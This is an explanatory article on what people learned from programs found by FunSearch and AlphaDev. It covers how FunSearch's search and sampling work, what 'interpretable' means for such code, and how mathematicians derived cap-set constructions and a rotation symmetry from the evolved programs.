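# What people learned from programs found by computer search: FunSearch and AlphaDev

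## What does it mean to learn from a program that a search found?

In program search, a computer generates and tests many candidate programs and keeps those that score best. Computer scientists have worked on it for decades, and in 2023 two Google DeepMind projects brought it wide attention. FunSearch produced short Python functions for problems in combinatorics and packing, and AlphaDev built sorting routines from processor instructions. Both found programs that beat the human-made results the researchers compared them with. People also read the winning programs from both projects and said they had learned of a symmetry in a combinatorics problem, a rule for packing, and an instruction that a sorting routine can do without.

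"Learned something" can mean many things. A person may follow every line of a program and still not understand why it works.

### How a program search works

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains program search by comparing it with a more familiar kind of computer search. Suppose someone wants a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) with 50 points and as many lines as possible, but no triangles and no closed loops of four lines. An ordinary search starts with a random graph, adds or removes a line, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this until no small change helps. A program search instead changes the text of a program that generates a graph, runs the new version, and scores the resulting graph.

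In each round of the search, a generator writes a candidate program, often by changing one of the better programs found so far. An *evaluator*, which is fixed code that people normally write beforehand, runs the candidate and scores it. High-scoring programs stay in a pool that the generator works from in the next round.

Georgiev and colleagues give reasons why searching among programs can be worthwhile, even though a call to a language model takes far more computation than moving one line in a graph. Many attractive mathematical objects, including the best graph in the example above, have short descriptions as code, and several different programs may generate the same object. The mediocre graphs on which an ordinary search gets stuck may have no simple program that generates them. A search among programs may therefore favour simple, orderly answers, which would also suit a human reader.

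Program search needs problems whose answers are easy to score but hard to find. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch, starts from this asymmetry. In bin packing, for example, the aim is to fit items of various sizes into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible. Counting the bins in a finished packing is easy, but finding the packing with the fewest bins is very hard for large collections of items. FunSearch's evaluator counts the bins and gives a higher score for a lower count. The score doesn't include clarity, so a program that nobody can follow scores higher than a clear one if it uses even one fewer bin.

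In the *online* version of the problem, items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next appears. People handle this with *heuristics*, decision rules that tend to work well but don't guarantee the best result. First fit puts each item into the first bin with enough room. Best fit puts it into the bin where it leaves the least room. These two rules were the *baselines* for FunSearch. A baseline is the best-known human-made program or rule that people compare with a discovered one. The comparison shows whether the search has found anything better, and it lets the reader examine the new program alongside a familiar one.

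### FunSearch and AlphaDev

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed FunSearch with academic colleagues in Wisconsin and Lyon, and *Nature* published the paper on 14 December 2023. The system searches over short Python functions that a language model writes and rewrites, while people supply the rest of the program. In one run, it searched for large cap sets, which are sets of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three distinct vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The largest known cap set for vectors with eight entries had 496 members. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. Other runs found bin-packing heuristics that used fewer bins than first fit and best fit on the test problems.

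DeepMind had published AlphaDev six months earlier, on 7 June 2023, also in *Nature*. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a search over sequences of assembly instructions, the elementary steps of a processor, such as copying a value or comparing two. The system learns by trial and error, with a reward for routines that are correct and fast. It found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, where the human benchmark takes 18, and one that sorts five numbers in 42 instead of 46. For four numbers it matched the benchmark at 28. The team translated AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers into C++, and the LLVM project, which maintains a widely used C++ standard library, adopted them.

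### A list, a network or a text

FunSearch returned a function of just over thirty lines that, together with a short fixed procedure, generates a large cap set of 512 vectors with eight entries each. A search could instead have printed the set itself as a list of 4,096 digits. Anyone could check that list by machine, but it is hard to tell from the digits how to think about the set or what to try with nine entries.

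A trained neural network is another kind of result, a large collection of numerical weights that together turn an input into an output. For bin packing, someone could train a network that takes the free space in every bin and the size of the next item, and outputs a choice of bin. People could run this network and record any number of its choices, but they could not work out its policy by reading the weights one by one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that networks typically need specialised hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against their design specifications.

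Each line of a program has a fixed meaning in a language that people already use, so a programmer can read the program without understanding the search that found it. In AlphaDev, for example, a neural network guides the choice of instructions, but a programmer can read the resulting 17 instructions without knowing anything about that network.

Whether people can learn from a program that a search found matters for AI safety. If a machine produces its findings as code that people can inspect, they can check the findings before relying on them and also learn from them, but only if they can understand the code. Georgiev and colleagues, who used FunSearch's successor AlphaEvolve, concede that many of its evolved programs are hard to interpret, even where mathematicians can study the objects that the programs found.

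### Four grades of understanding

A small packing rule will show what there is to understand. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, wrote it by hand after studying FunSearch's packing heuristics. Bins hold 150 units, and items come in whole sizes from 20 to 100. With the two thresholds that worked best in their tests for this case, the rule reads:

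1. If the item would leave 5 units or fewer free in some bin, put it into the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise put it into the first open bin where it would leave at least 24 units free.
3. If there is no such bin, start a new one.

A program is *readable* if a competent person can follow what each line does. This one is easily readable, since it consists of two comparisons and a fallback.

A program is *predictable* if a reader can say correctly what it will do on new inputs. Suppose three bins are open, with 47, 68 and 100 units free. An item of 45 would go into the first bin, leaving 2 units. An item of 50 does not fit there; it would leave 18 units in the second bin and 50 in the third, so the rule would put it in the third. An item of 85 fits only in the third bin, where it would leave 15, so the rule would start a new bin. A reader can work this out in a few seconds with a pencil, but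 most readers would have to run the rule to find out how many bins it will use for 500 random items.

The program is *explained* once a reader can say why it works as well as it does. Best fit would have put the item of 50 into the second bin and left 18 units free, a gap nothing could fill because no item is smaller than 20. The hand-written rule accepts a very small gap and otherwise keeps enough room for another item. Herrmann and Pallez attribute its advantage to the lower limit on item size combined with a large number of items, because leaving room only helps if a later item fills it. In their tests, the rule did 2.71% better than best fit on average. Its three lines don't contain the number 20, so a reader who had the code but knew nothing about the items could predict every placement without knowing why the rule works.

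The last grade is the *reusable idea*, an insight that a person can state without the code and use to build something else. Here it is roughly "fill a bin almost to the brim, or leave room for another item". The code alone gives a second threshold of 24, but someone who understands the idea will know to try a higher one when items are 30 units and up. Herrmann and Pallez applied the idea to other ranges of item sizes by resetting the thresholds. Their test for a scientifically interesting idea combines the last two grades. The idea should give insight into why a method works, people should be able to communicate it apart from the code, and it should be capable of guiding new methods beyond the original setting.

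The grades tend to build on one another, but a reader can skip some. For example, a mathematician may notice one useful feature in a program and use it elsewhere without understanding the rest.

### What "interpretable" promises

Most of the literature on these programs uses the word "interpretable", but different writers use it for different degrees of understanding. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, were working on summaries of large data sets, not programs. They call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results", which requires the user's predictions to be quick as well as correct.

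The definition is attractive because researchers can measure it. Kim and colleagues showed people a few typical and atypical pictures from each of several groups of animals and asked them to assign a new picture to its group. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the results in seminar slides that carry the paper's title. People who saw these examples answered 87.5% of questions correctly at 1.37 minutes per question, against 56% at 1.86 minutes for people who saw all the raw images. Only four people took part, which Jitkrittum notes as a weakness. The pilot shows how one might test understanding, but it provides no evidence about code.

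The FunSearch paper claims much less. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that their programs tend to be interpretable, by which they mean "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". Their example of such a list is an admissible set, a set of vectors that specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. It has more than 200,000 vectors, while the program that generates it has a few lines. This is a low standard, because a program could be easier to read than such a list even if its readers failed every prediction test. The researchers support their claim with their own experience as readers, in particular a symmetry that they spotted in one program and used to get better results. The symmetry is a reusable idea, but one success doesn't show how often readers should expect to find one.

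In DeepMind's public announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) write that the system "isn't a black box" and quote the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg on its solutions: "When I study them, I learn something." Few people are better placed to judge, since Ellenberg had earlier made an important advance on the cap set problem, but he is also a co-author of the FunSearch paper. His remark is good testimony that an expert can learn from these programs, but it doesn't show what a less specialised reader would learn.

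Herrmann and Pallez hold FunSearch to a stricter standard. They quote the definition by Kim and colleagues, but also expect an interpretable program to let people understand the reasons for its behaviour and gain new knowledge from it. In applying the definition, they ask whether someone looking at a packing heuristic could have predicted that it would beat best fit. This is harder than what Kim and colleagues asked their four volunteers. A reader might correctly place every item by hand and still not foresee the total number of bins, so answering the question comes closer to explaining the heuristic. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "interpretable" means. A heuristic can be far easier to read than a list of numbers and still be largely opaque to experts, as Herrmann and Pallez concluded about some of FunSearch's.

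## How does FunSearch find its programs?

At the end of a FunSearch run, people read one short function that fits into a program they wrote. What they can learn from it depends partly on what the search could change and which programs it favoured.

### What people write before the search starts

A run begins with a *specification*, a small Python file containing an `evaluate` function that computes the score, a `solve` function that produces a solution, and a first version of the one function that the search will rewrite. The rest of the file stays fixed and forms the *skeleton*. In principle the language model could write all of `solve`, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues got much better results when they wrote the routine parts themselves and left only the critical decision to the model.

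For cap sets, the skeleton is a *greedy* procedure: it takes the best-looking option at each step and never revises a choice. Shortened and with simpler names, it looks like this:

```python
# Human-written and fixed throughout the run
def evaluate(n):
    result = solve(n)
    return len(result) if is_cap_set(result) else None

def solve(n):
    queue = sorted(every_vector(n),
                   key=lambda v: priority(v, n), reverse=True)
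    chosen = []
    for v in queue:
        if still_a_cap_set(chosen, v):
            chosen.append(v)
    return chosen

# Human-written first version; the search rewrites the body
def priority(v, n):
    return 0.0
```

The *priority function* gives each vector a number. `solve` goes through all the vectors once, from the highest number to the lowest, and adds each one unless the result would no longer be a cap set. A person wrote every line above, and the search can replace only the last one.

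For example, there are nine vectors with two entries. The first version of `priority` gives all nine the same score, so `solve` takes them in numerical order. It accepts 00 and 01, then rejects 02 because 00, 01 and 02 sum to zero modulo 3. It then accepts 10 and 11 and rejects the rest. The resulting set of four is the largest possible. With longer vectors, the same starting function accepts exactly the vectors that contain no 2. For eight entries, that gives a set of 256, far smaller than the best set known before FunSearch, which had 496. The search has to find a better order for the 6,561 eight-entry vectors.

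Because `solve` checks each vector before adding it, the result is a cap set whatever numbers the priority function returns. A bad function produces a small but valid set, so almost any function that runs gets a usable score. The function looks at one vector at a time and has no information about the vectors already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such simple functions did so well, and they got no better results from functions that could take the chosen vectors into account. Ignoring the chosen vectors makes the function easier to read, but a reader still has to remember that `solve` may leave out a high-priority vector because it clashes with earlier ones.

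In the skeleton for bin packing, the evolving function scores each bin with room for the next item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The researchers started this search from best fit, a single line of code that scores a bin as minus the space that would remain in it.

### The prompt and the language model

In each cycle, FunSearch draws two earlier versions of the function from its database and builds a prompt from them. For cap sets, the prompt is an unfinished Python file that starts with a line describing the program as one that finds large cap sets. The lower-scoring function comes next, renamed `priority_v0`. The higher-scoring one follows, renamed `priority_v1`, with a comment describing it as an improved version of `priority_v0`. The file ends with the first line of `priority_v2` and a comment describing this function as an improved version of `priority_v1`. The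 language model then writes the body of `priority_v2` by continuing the text.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this *best-shot prompting*. The prompt leaves out `evaluate`, `solve` and the scores, so the model gets a brief description of what the function is for and two examples in order of quality, but not how far apart their scores are. The researchers expected that the model could find patterns across the two examples and extend them. Two examples worked better than one, but adding more brought diminishing returns.

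The model was Codey, which Google had built on its PaLM 2 models and trained further on code. It was *frozen*, meaning its weights didn't change during a run, so all progress accumulated in the database of programs. The model had access to earlier successes only through the two functions in the prompt. The team chose a fast model over a slower and better one because the search needs so many attempts. Each prompt yielded four new functions.

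Romera-Paredes told Scientific American that the FunSearch team uses the language model "as a creativity engine", and that some of its programs are too broken to run. In a sceptical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) argues that the model supplies mutations for a genetic algorithm, a kind of search that varies candidates and selects among them, and that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. Despite their difference in tone, the two accounts of the mechanism are similar. The FunSearch paper itself suggests that the model makes little use of the problem's context and mainly supplies varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea.

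The model learned from code that people wrote, so the functions it proposes tend to look like human code, with familiar loops and conditions. Older kinds of program search change code by fixed rules and lack this tendency.

### Running, scoring and storing

The system puts each new function into the skeleton, and an evaluator runs the complete program in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that blocks internet access and limits memory. A cap-set program had 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory, and a bin-packing program five minutes and five gigabytes. The evaluator tries each program on several inputs, such as different vector lengths or different collections of items, and combines the results into one score, for example by taking the mean. The system discards programs that crash, exceed the limits or return something invalid.

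It also discards any function that calls one of the earlier versions in its prompt, so each stored function is self-contained. The model might otherwise write a `priority_v2` that takes the result of `priority_v1` and adds a small correction. After many cycles, a reader would have to trace such a function back through a long chain of earlier versions.

The surviving functions go into the database and can appear in later prompts. Many copies of the model and many evaluators run in parallel without waiting for each other.

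### Islands and clusters

A search that always built on its current best program could easily get stuck with a database full of variants of one idea, none of them easy to improve by a small change. To avoid this, FunSearch keeps ten separate populations, called *islands*, and starts each with a copy of the initial function. For every prompt, the system picks an island at random, takes both of the prompt's functions from it and stores the new ones on the same island.

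Every four hours, FunSearch compares its ten islands by their best programs. It deletes all the programs on the five worst islands and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen island among the other five. This happens about a dozen times in a two-day run.

Within an island, programs that have identical scores on every input form a *cluster*. Suppose two functions both produce sets of 112, 236 and 480 vectors for six, seven and eight entries. They belong to the same cluster, even if their code has nothing in common. To choose a function for the prompt, the system first draws a cluster and then a program from it. The chance of drawing cluster *i*, with score *s_i*, follows the *Boltzmann formula*:

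```
p_i = exp(s_i / T) / (sum of exp(s_j / T) over all clusters j)

T   = 0.1 × (1 − (n mod 30,000) / 30,000)
```

Here *n* is the number of programs that the island has stored. The lower the *temperature* T, the more strongly the choice favours clusters with better scores. T falls steadily from 0.1 towards zero while the island gains 30,000 programs. It then jumps back to 0.1, which gives lower-scoring clusters a somewhat better chance again.

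Even at a temperature of 0.1, the choice can strongly favor the better cluster, depending on the scale of the scores. Suppose that the evaluator tests only vectors with eight entries, and that two clusters have scores of 480 and 481. The better cluster is then exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely to supply the program. If the score were instead a mean over six vector lengths, one extra vector at one length would raise it by only 1/6 of a point, and the odds would be about five to one. Where scores are whole numbers, an island draws almost entirely on its best cluster, so most of the variety must come from having ten islands.

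### How much shorter programs gain

Once the system has chosen a cluster, it draws shorter programs from it more often than longer ones. *Length pressure* is any part of a search that favours shorter programs, and this is the only step in FunSearch that explicitly measures length. It counts characters and gives each program in the cluster a weight:

```
weight = exp(−(length − shortest) / longest)
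```

"Shortest" and "longest" refer to the lengths in that cluster. A program's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The rule also includes a temperature, but the researchers set it to 1, so it has no effect.

The formula printed in the paper is different, and taken literally it does the opposite. It starts from negative lengths, so the number it divides by is negative too, and this reverses the preference. The pseudocode that Romera-Paredes and colleagues give in the supplement repeats the formula, although its caption promises higher probability for shorter programs. The Python code that the team released uses positive lengths and puts the minus sign at the end, as above. Since this agrees with the paper's description in words, the error appears to be one of notation only. For a cluster of three programs, the two versions give these chances:

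| Length in characters | Released code | Printed formula, taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 600 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Under the rule in the released code, the shortest program in a cluster is about twice as likely to enter the prompt as one three times its length. Because the fraction in the formula always stays below 1, the shortest program is never more than 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as any other in its cluster, even one a hundred times as long. Longer programs can still be chosen more often overall if there are enough of them. If a cluster has one program of 200 characters and nine of 600, the longer ones are chosen about 82% of the time.

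FunSearch's preference for shorter programs is weak compared with its preference for higher scores. In the example with whole-number scores, one extra vector multiplied a cluster's chances of being chosen by 22,000. If a function triples in length and gains one vector, it moves into a better cluster, where FunSearch doesn't compare it with its shorter parent. Two programs with the same overall score but different results on individual inputs are also in different clusters, so FunSearch doesn't compare their lengths either. When it restarts an island, it copies the best-scoring program from a surviving island, and if several programs tie, it takes the oldest, not the shortest.

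Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch "implicitly encourages concise programs". The explicit rule can be only part of the reason. Its two-to-one preference might add up over many thousands of prompts if short examples lead the model to write short functions, but the researchers didn't test this by running the search without the rule. The team removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added comments before printing the discovered functions in the supplement. Strong pressure to keep programs short would probably have eliminated the unused lines during the search.

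### Scale and cost

FunSearch generated on the order of a million functions to get the published results. A typical run used 15 *samplers*, machines with special hardware for running the language model, and about 150 evaluators (the supplement lists 140) on cheap ordinary processors. This division of labour made sense because testing a single program can take minutes.

The search for one of the large admissible sets went through about two million functions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that such an experiment would occupy 15 graphics processors and five servers for two days, cost $800 to $1,400 on Google's cloud service, and use 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity. These estimates are for StarCoder, a freely available model with 15 billion parameters, not for the Codey runs that produced the main results.

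One run is not always enough. Only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set with 512 vectors. If each run had cost as much as the admissible-set experiment, all 140 would have cost between $112,000 and $196,000. Other problems were much easier. In bin packing, all ten runs in the team's analysis beat both first fit and best fit.

At this scale, people can read only a tiny fraction of the functions the model writes, so probably nobody will ever see one that expresses a useful idea clearly but scores slightly lower than the best ones.

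### Which problems suit the search

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best under three conditions. The evaluator has to be fast, because it runs so often. The score has to reflect small improvements, not just success or failure. It must also be possible to write a skeleton with one isolated part for the search to improve.

Theorem proving is outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score a failed proof by how close it came. MAX-SAT is within scope. The aim is to assign true or false to a set of variables so that as many logical conditions as possible hold, and the number that hold is a natural score. FunSearch also needs a skeleton, and to write one, someone has to understand the task well enough to separate the decision that matters from the routine work around it. The reader of the finished function therefore already knows what its output is for.

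In slides for a conference keynote, Romera Paredes (2024) describes the scope slightly differently, asking for a fast verifier and for problems that concise code can solve, "say, < 100 lines of code". By this account, FunSearch's programs are short partly because the researchers choose problems where they expect a short program to do well. We can therefore learn little from them about what FunSearch would produce on problems that need long programs.

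## What did mathematicians learn from the cap-set programs?

The cap set problem gave the FunSearch team its best evidence that people can learn from programs found by search. The researchers read two of the programs closely. From one they worked out a plain description of a record-sized cap set, and in the other they found a symmetry they used to get better results.

### Sets with no three in a line

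Three vectors sum to zero modulo 3 exactly when, at every position, their entries are all the same or all different. With two entries there are nine vectors, which fit on a grid:

```
02  12  22
01  11  21
00  10  20
```

The triples that sum to zero are the lines of this grid: three rows, three columns and six diagonals. Some diagonals, such as 01, 10 and 22, leave the grid on one side and come back on the other. A cap set contains no complete line. The four vectors that FunSearch's starting function picks, 00, 01, 10 and 11, form a cap set.

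No set of five vectors works. Each row can hold at most two of them, so the rows would have to hold two, two and one. Besides its row, three lines pass through the vector that is alone in its row, and each of the other four vectors lies on one of these lines. Two of those four must therefore lie on the same line through it, which puts three of the five vectors in a line.

The largest cap sets for three, four, five and six entries have 9, 20, 45 and 112 vectors. Nobody knows the maximum for more than six entries. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are about 3^1600 possibilities for eight entries, too many to check one by one. The problem interests mathematicians partly as a model for other questions about three-way interactions, and partly because they don't agree on what the answer is likely to be. Terence Tao once called it "perhaps my favourite open question".

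The earlier record for vectors with eight entries was a cap set of 496 vectors, built by a complicated way of combining smaller cap sets. FunSearch found one of 512 without such a method to start from. For vectors with three to seven entries, it matched the best known sizes.

### Reading the program behind the 512 vectors

After a successful run, the researchers looked at the cap set before they looked at the evolved priority function that produced it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report in their supplement that, in the order the greedy procedure added them, the first 128 vectors contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries each, and the last 128 had five. A cap set is unordered, so the pattern was visible only because the procedure had added the vectors from highest priority to lowest.

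There are 256 vectors of length eight without a zero, and the set contained half of them. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the code. For a vector `v` without zeros, with its entries numbered 0 to 7, the evolved function amounts to this:

```python
score = 8 + 64
if v[1] == v[7]: score *= 1.5
if v[2] == v[6]: score *= 1.5
if v[3] == v[5]: score *= 1.5
score += 8
if v[1] == v[7]: score *= 1.5
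if v[2] == v[6]: score *= 1.5
```

The function compares entries at mirrored positions, and the researchers call each match a *reflection*. A vector with three reflections scores 564.75, and a vector with two reflections scores at least 255. A vector with one reflection scores at most 174, and any vector containing a zero scores at most 192. The vectors with two or three reflections therefore come first, and there are exactly 128 of them. The greedy procedure accepts them all, because three vectors containing only 1s and 2s can't sum to zero unless they are identical. A reader can therefore predict and explain what the program does for this quarter of the set.

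The rest was harder. For vectors with zeros, the priority depends on where the zeros fall, through a series of multiplications by 4, 2, 1 and a half, and the greedy procedure then throws out many high-priority vectors because they clash with earlier ones. For example, a vector that is nonzero only in its first three positions has a priority of 176. That is more than any of the 128 vectors with five nonzero entries gets, yet the finished set contains no vector of this kind. The researchers found the remaining rules by studying the vectors that did get in, with reflections as a guide. They then wrote a new function by hand that lists the whole set without any greedy procedure. It joins four groups of equal size:

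| Nonzero entries | Where they are | Further condition | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | everywhere | at least two reflections | 128 |
| 4 | one of 8 listed sets of positions | none | 8 × 16 = 128 |
| 4 | one of 16 other listed sets | exactly one reflection | 16 × 8 = 128 |
| 5 | zeros in one of 8 listed triples | at most one reflection, and two conditions on products of mirrored entries | 8 × 16 = 128 |

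The evolved code supplied the ordering and the idea of comparing mirrored entries. People added the lists of positions, the division into four groups and the conditions on products, none of which appear in the code, so the tidy construction that the paper prints beside the program is largely their work. They think the first rule would have been harder to find from the vectors alone. That seems right, since someone with only a list of 128 vectors would have had to guess which features to compare.

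The hand-written version also resembled Raymond Hill's 1973 cap set, the largest possible for vectors with six entries. Hill's set consists of half of the 64 vectors without zeros, together with every vector whose nonzero entries fill exactly one of ten listed triples of positions, for a total of 32 + 80 = 112 vectors. The researchers wrote both sets as code side by side and called the similarity striking. They hoped someone would study whether such constructions extend to more entries. They didn't explain why their particular lists of positions produce sets with no three vectors in a line, though a computer could confirm that they do.

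### A proof by way of Hill's cap

Almost three years later, Holden (2026) explained the 512 vectors in *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*, deriving them from Hill's cap by a procedure called a reflection lift. Holden's reflection swaps 1s and 2s and is unrelated to what the FunSearch team called reflections, which are matching entries.

Swapping 1 and 2 in the last two entries of every vector in Hill's cap leaves the set unchanged. Each vector can be split into a beginning, its first four entries, and an ending, its last two. Each of the nine possible endings then has a list of beginnings that occur with it. The ending 00 has 16 beginnings. The other eight endings form four opposite pairs, such as 01 and 02, and both members of a pair have the same list. These four shared lists contain 48 beginnings in total.

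The lift replaces the two-entry endings with four-entry ones:

1. The 16 beginnings that went with 00 now go with each of the eight endings that have a single nonzero entry.
2. The beginnings that went with the first opposite pair go with each of the eight endings whose only zero is in first place. The second pair's go with the endings whose only zero is in second place, and so on.

This gives 8 × 16 + 8 × 48 = 512 vectors with eight entries, no three of which sum to zero. Three different new endings can sum to zero in only two ways. Either one has a single nonzero entry and the other two have their only zero in the same place, or all three have their only zero in different places. Each case corresponds to three endings in Hill's cap that also sum to zero, so if three lifted vectors with different endings summed to zero, three vectors in Hill's cap would too, and none do. If the three endings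 are equal, the beginnings come from one list, which is itself a cap set, so they can't sum to zero either.

Holden checked by computer, over all 6,561 vectors, that the result becomes the FunSearch set after a change of coordinates. The same lift turns a known cap set of 236 vectors with seven entries each into a cap set of 1,104 vectors with nine entries each. The previous best for nine entries was 1,082, which FunSearch had matched. The new set has three layers, and the outer two are copies of the FunSearch set. For eleven entries, Holden reports a cap set of 5,744 vectors, up from 5,504, using a different construction that also starts from Hill's cap.

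So the set now has an explanation, and the resemblance that the FunSearch team noticed was real. The proof does not depend on the evolved function, and the computer check compares Holden's set with the membership rule that people wrote by hand. In principle, anyone could have built the 512 vectors from Hill's cap at any time since 1973. Knowing that a set of that size existed, and having a clean description to compare with, presumably made the derivation easier to find. Holden also used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra for exploration, code and drafting.

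### From small cap sets to large ones

The second program that the researchers read concerns how fast cap sets grow as vectors get longer. Writing each vector of one cap set in front of each vector of another produces a cap set of longer vectors. Hill's 112 vectors with six entries therefore give 112² with twelve, 112³ with eighteen, and so on. To compare cap sets of different lengths, mathematicians take the *n*-th root of the size, where *n* is the number of entries. The *capacity* C is the least upper bound of this figure over all cap sets. Hill's set gives a lower bound for C of 112^(1/6), or about 2.196. The 512-vector set gives only 512^(1/8), about 2.181, so joining copies of the new record set in this way doesn't improve the bound.

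The better bounds combine several small cap sets according to a pattern. Yves Edel published the method in 2004, and Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, developed it further. The pattern is an *admissible set*, a collection of words in the digits 0, 1 and 2 that meets these conditions:

- All words have the same length *n* and the same number *w* of nonzero digits.
- No two words have their nonzero digits in exactly the same places.
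- For any three different words, there is a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2.

A(n, w) stands for admissible sets of this kind, and I(n, w) for a full-size one, which has a word for every choice of *w* positions.

The building blocks are three cap sets, B0, B1 and B2, whose vectors all have the same length. The sum of one vector from each set must never be zero, nor must the sum of two vectors from B0 and one from B1 or B2. The construction replaces each 0 in a word with a vector from B0, each 1 with one from B1 and each 2 with one from B2, in every possible way. For example, the words 100, 010 and 001 with B0 = {0} and B1 = {1, 2} give the six vectors 100, 200, 010, 020, 001 and 002, which form a cap set.

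These conditions guarantee that the construction always gives a cap set. If three of the resulting vectors come from three different words, then by the third condition there is a position where their blocks can't sum to zero. If two come from one word and the third from another, the two words have equally many nonzero digits in different places, so at some position the shared word has a 0 and the other doesn't. At that position, two of the blocks are from B0 and one is from B1 or B2, and these sets were chosen so that such a sum is never zero. If all three come from the same word, they belong to an ordinary product of cap sets, which is itself a cap set.

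If B1 and B2 have *b1* vectors each, B0 has *b0*, and the blocks have *L* entries, the result is a cap set of known size and length:

```
size   = |A| × b1^w × b0^(n − w)
length = n × L
C      ≥ size^(1 / length)
```

Here |A| is the number of words. The usual blocks have six entries. B1 and B2 are two versions of Hill's cap with 112 vectors each, and B0 has only 12 vectors, so every 0 in a word is expensive. One can first build a better B0 from words that have a single 0, with only 1s before it and only 2s after it. Five such words of length five turn the blocks into larger ones with 30 entries, of sizes 112^5 and 5 × 12 × 112^4. The small block is now more than half as large as the others. With these blocks, the 3,003 words of I(15, 10) give a cap set with 450 entries, of size

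```
3,003 × (112^5)^10 × (60 × 112^4)^5
```

Its 450th root is 2.219486, which is the bound that Romera-Paredes and colleagues report for this admissible set. Other published bounds come from different admissible sets:

| Lower bound on C | Admissible set | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2173 | I(10, 5) | Edel |
| 2.2180 | I(11, 7) | Tyrrell |
| 2.2184 | I(12, 7) | FunSearch |
| 2.2194 | I(15, 10) | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
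| 2.2202 | part of A(24, 17), 237,984 words | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |

The best upper bound, by Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt, is about 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound by 0.0022, the largest step in twenty years and about 0.4% of the distance to the upper bound. Tyrrell had calculated that the method can't get past about 2.233 with the usual six-entry blocks, even if all the admissible sets it could use exist. He expected no significant gain from finding more of them by computer, and that forecast still looks fair. I(15, 10) gives a bound that holds for arbitrarily long vectors, but it is a single finite object, as *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out, and such an object can be found without anyone understanding it.

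### The symmetry in the I(12, 7) program

FunSearch first found a full-size I(12, 7) with a short priority function, a loop with four conditions. To understand what the function did, Romera-Paredes and colleagues read it and also ran the search again for a more readable one. They kept the size of the admissible set as the score, but subtracted a millionth of a point for every word left out of the set despite having a higher priority than some word in it. They reasoned that a function that relies less on the greedy procedure to weed out bad words describes the set more directly. The new function was longer, with nine conditions, but the researchers, who had designed the test themselves, found its regularities easier to see.

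In the new function, a typical condition depends on digit *i* of a word and the digits four and eight places earlier. The words have twelve digits, and negative indices in Python count back from the end, so these three positions always form one of the groups {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} or {3, 7, 11}. The loop otherwise uses *i* only through its remainder after division by 4, which is the same for every position in a group. Rotating the three digits within any group therefore leaves the priority unchanged.

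This fact about the function need not carry over to the set, because the greedy procedure might accept a word and later reject its rotated version for clashing with a word accepted in between. The researchers checked the finished set and found that every such rotation left it unchanged. They called admissible sets with this property *symmetric*.

They then guessed that large symmetric sets exist for other lengths and rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets. Each group of three digits takes one of seven patterns (000, 001, 002, 012, 021, 111 or 222), and each pattern stands for itself and its rotations. They left out patterns such as 112, whose rotations (112, 121 and 211) have nonzero digits in the same places and so can't belong to the same admissible set. They also proved that any collection of patterns that passes two tests expands into an admissible set. For words of length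 24, using these patterns reduces the number of candidates from about 282 billion to fewer than 6 million.

The narrower search soon found full-size symmetric sets for lengths 3, 6, 9 and 12 with every possible number of nonzero digits. The researchers then found I(15, 10), a partial set in A(21, 15) that gives a bound of 2.2200, and the partial set in A(24, 17). The bound had risen by 0.0004 before they used the symmetry, and it rose by another 0.0018 afterwards.

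This is a *reusable idea* in the full sense. It can be stated in a sentence without the code ("try sets that are unchanged by rotation within groups of three"), and people used it to build a different search that found better sets. Assuming a symmetry to shrink a search is an old trick in combinatorics, and Tyrrell had already narrowed the search with constraints that came partly from "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". The program provided a better guess about which restriction to try. Someone with only the 792 words could also have tested them for symmetries by computer, but they would have had to think of doing so, whereas the repeated `i % 4` in the code showed which groups to check.

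The guess worked, and the researchers proved that their patterns expand correctly, but they did not explain why such large sets should have this symmetry.

### How much the symmetry helped

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that looks for a way to make a list of logical conditions true together. Tyrrell had used one to find I(11, 7). For each size, they fixed ten yes-or-no variables in all 1,024 possible ways and ran a separate copy of the solver on each for at least 50 hours. The results were:

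| Method | I(9, 5) | I(10, 6) | I(11, 7) | I(12, 7) | I(15, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | found | no | no | no | no |
| FunSearch | found | found | found | found | no |
| SAT solver with Tyrrell's constraints | found | found | found | no | no |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | found | found | found | found | found |

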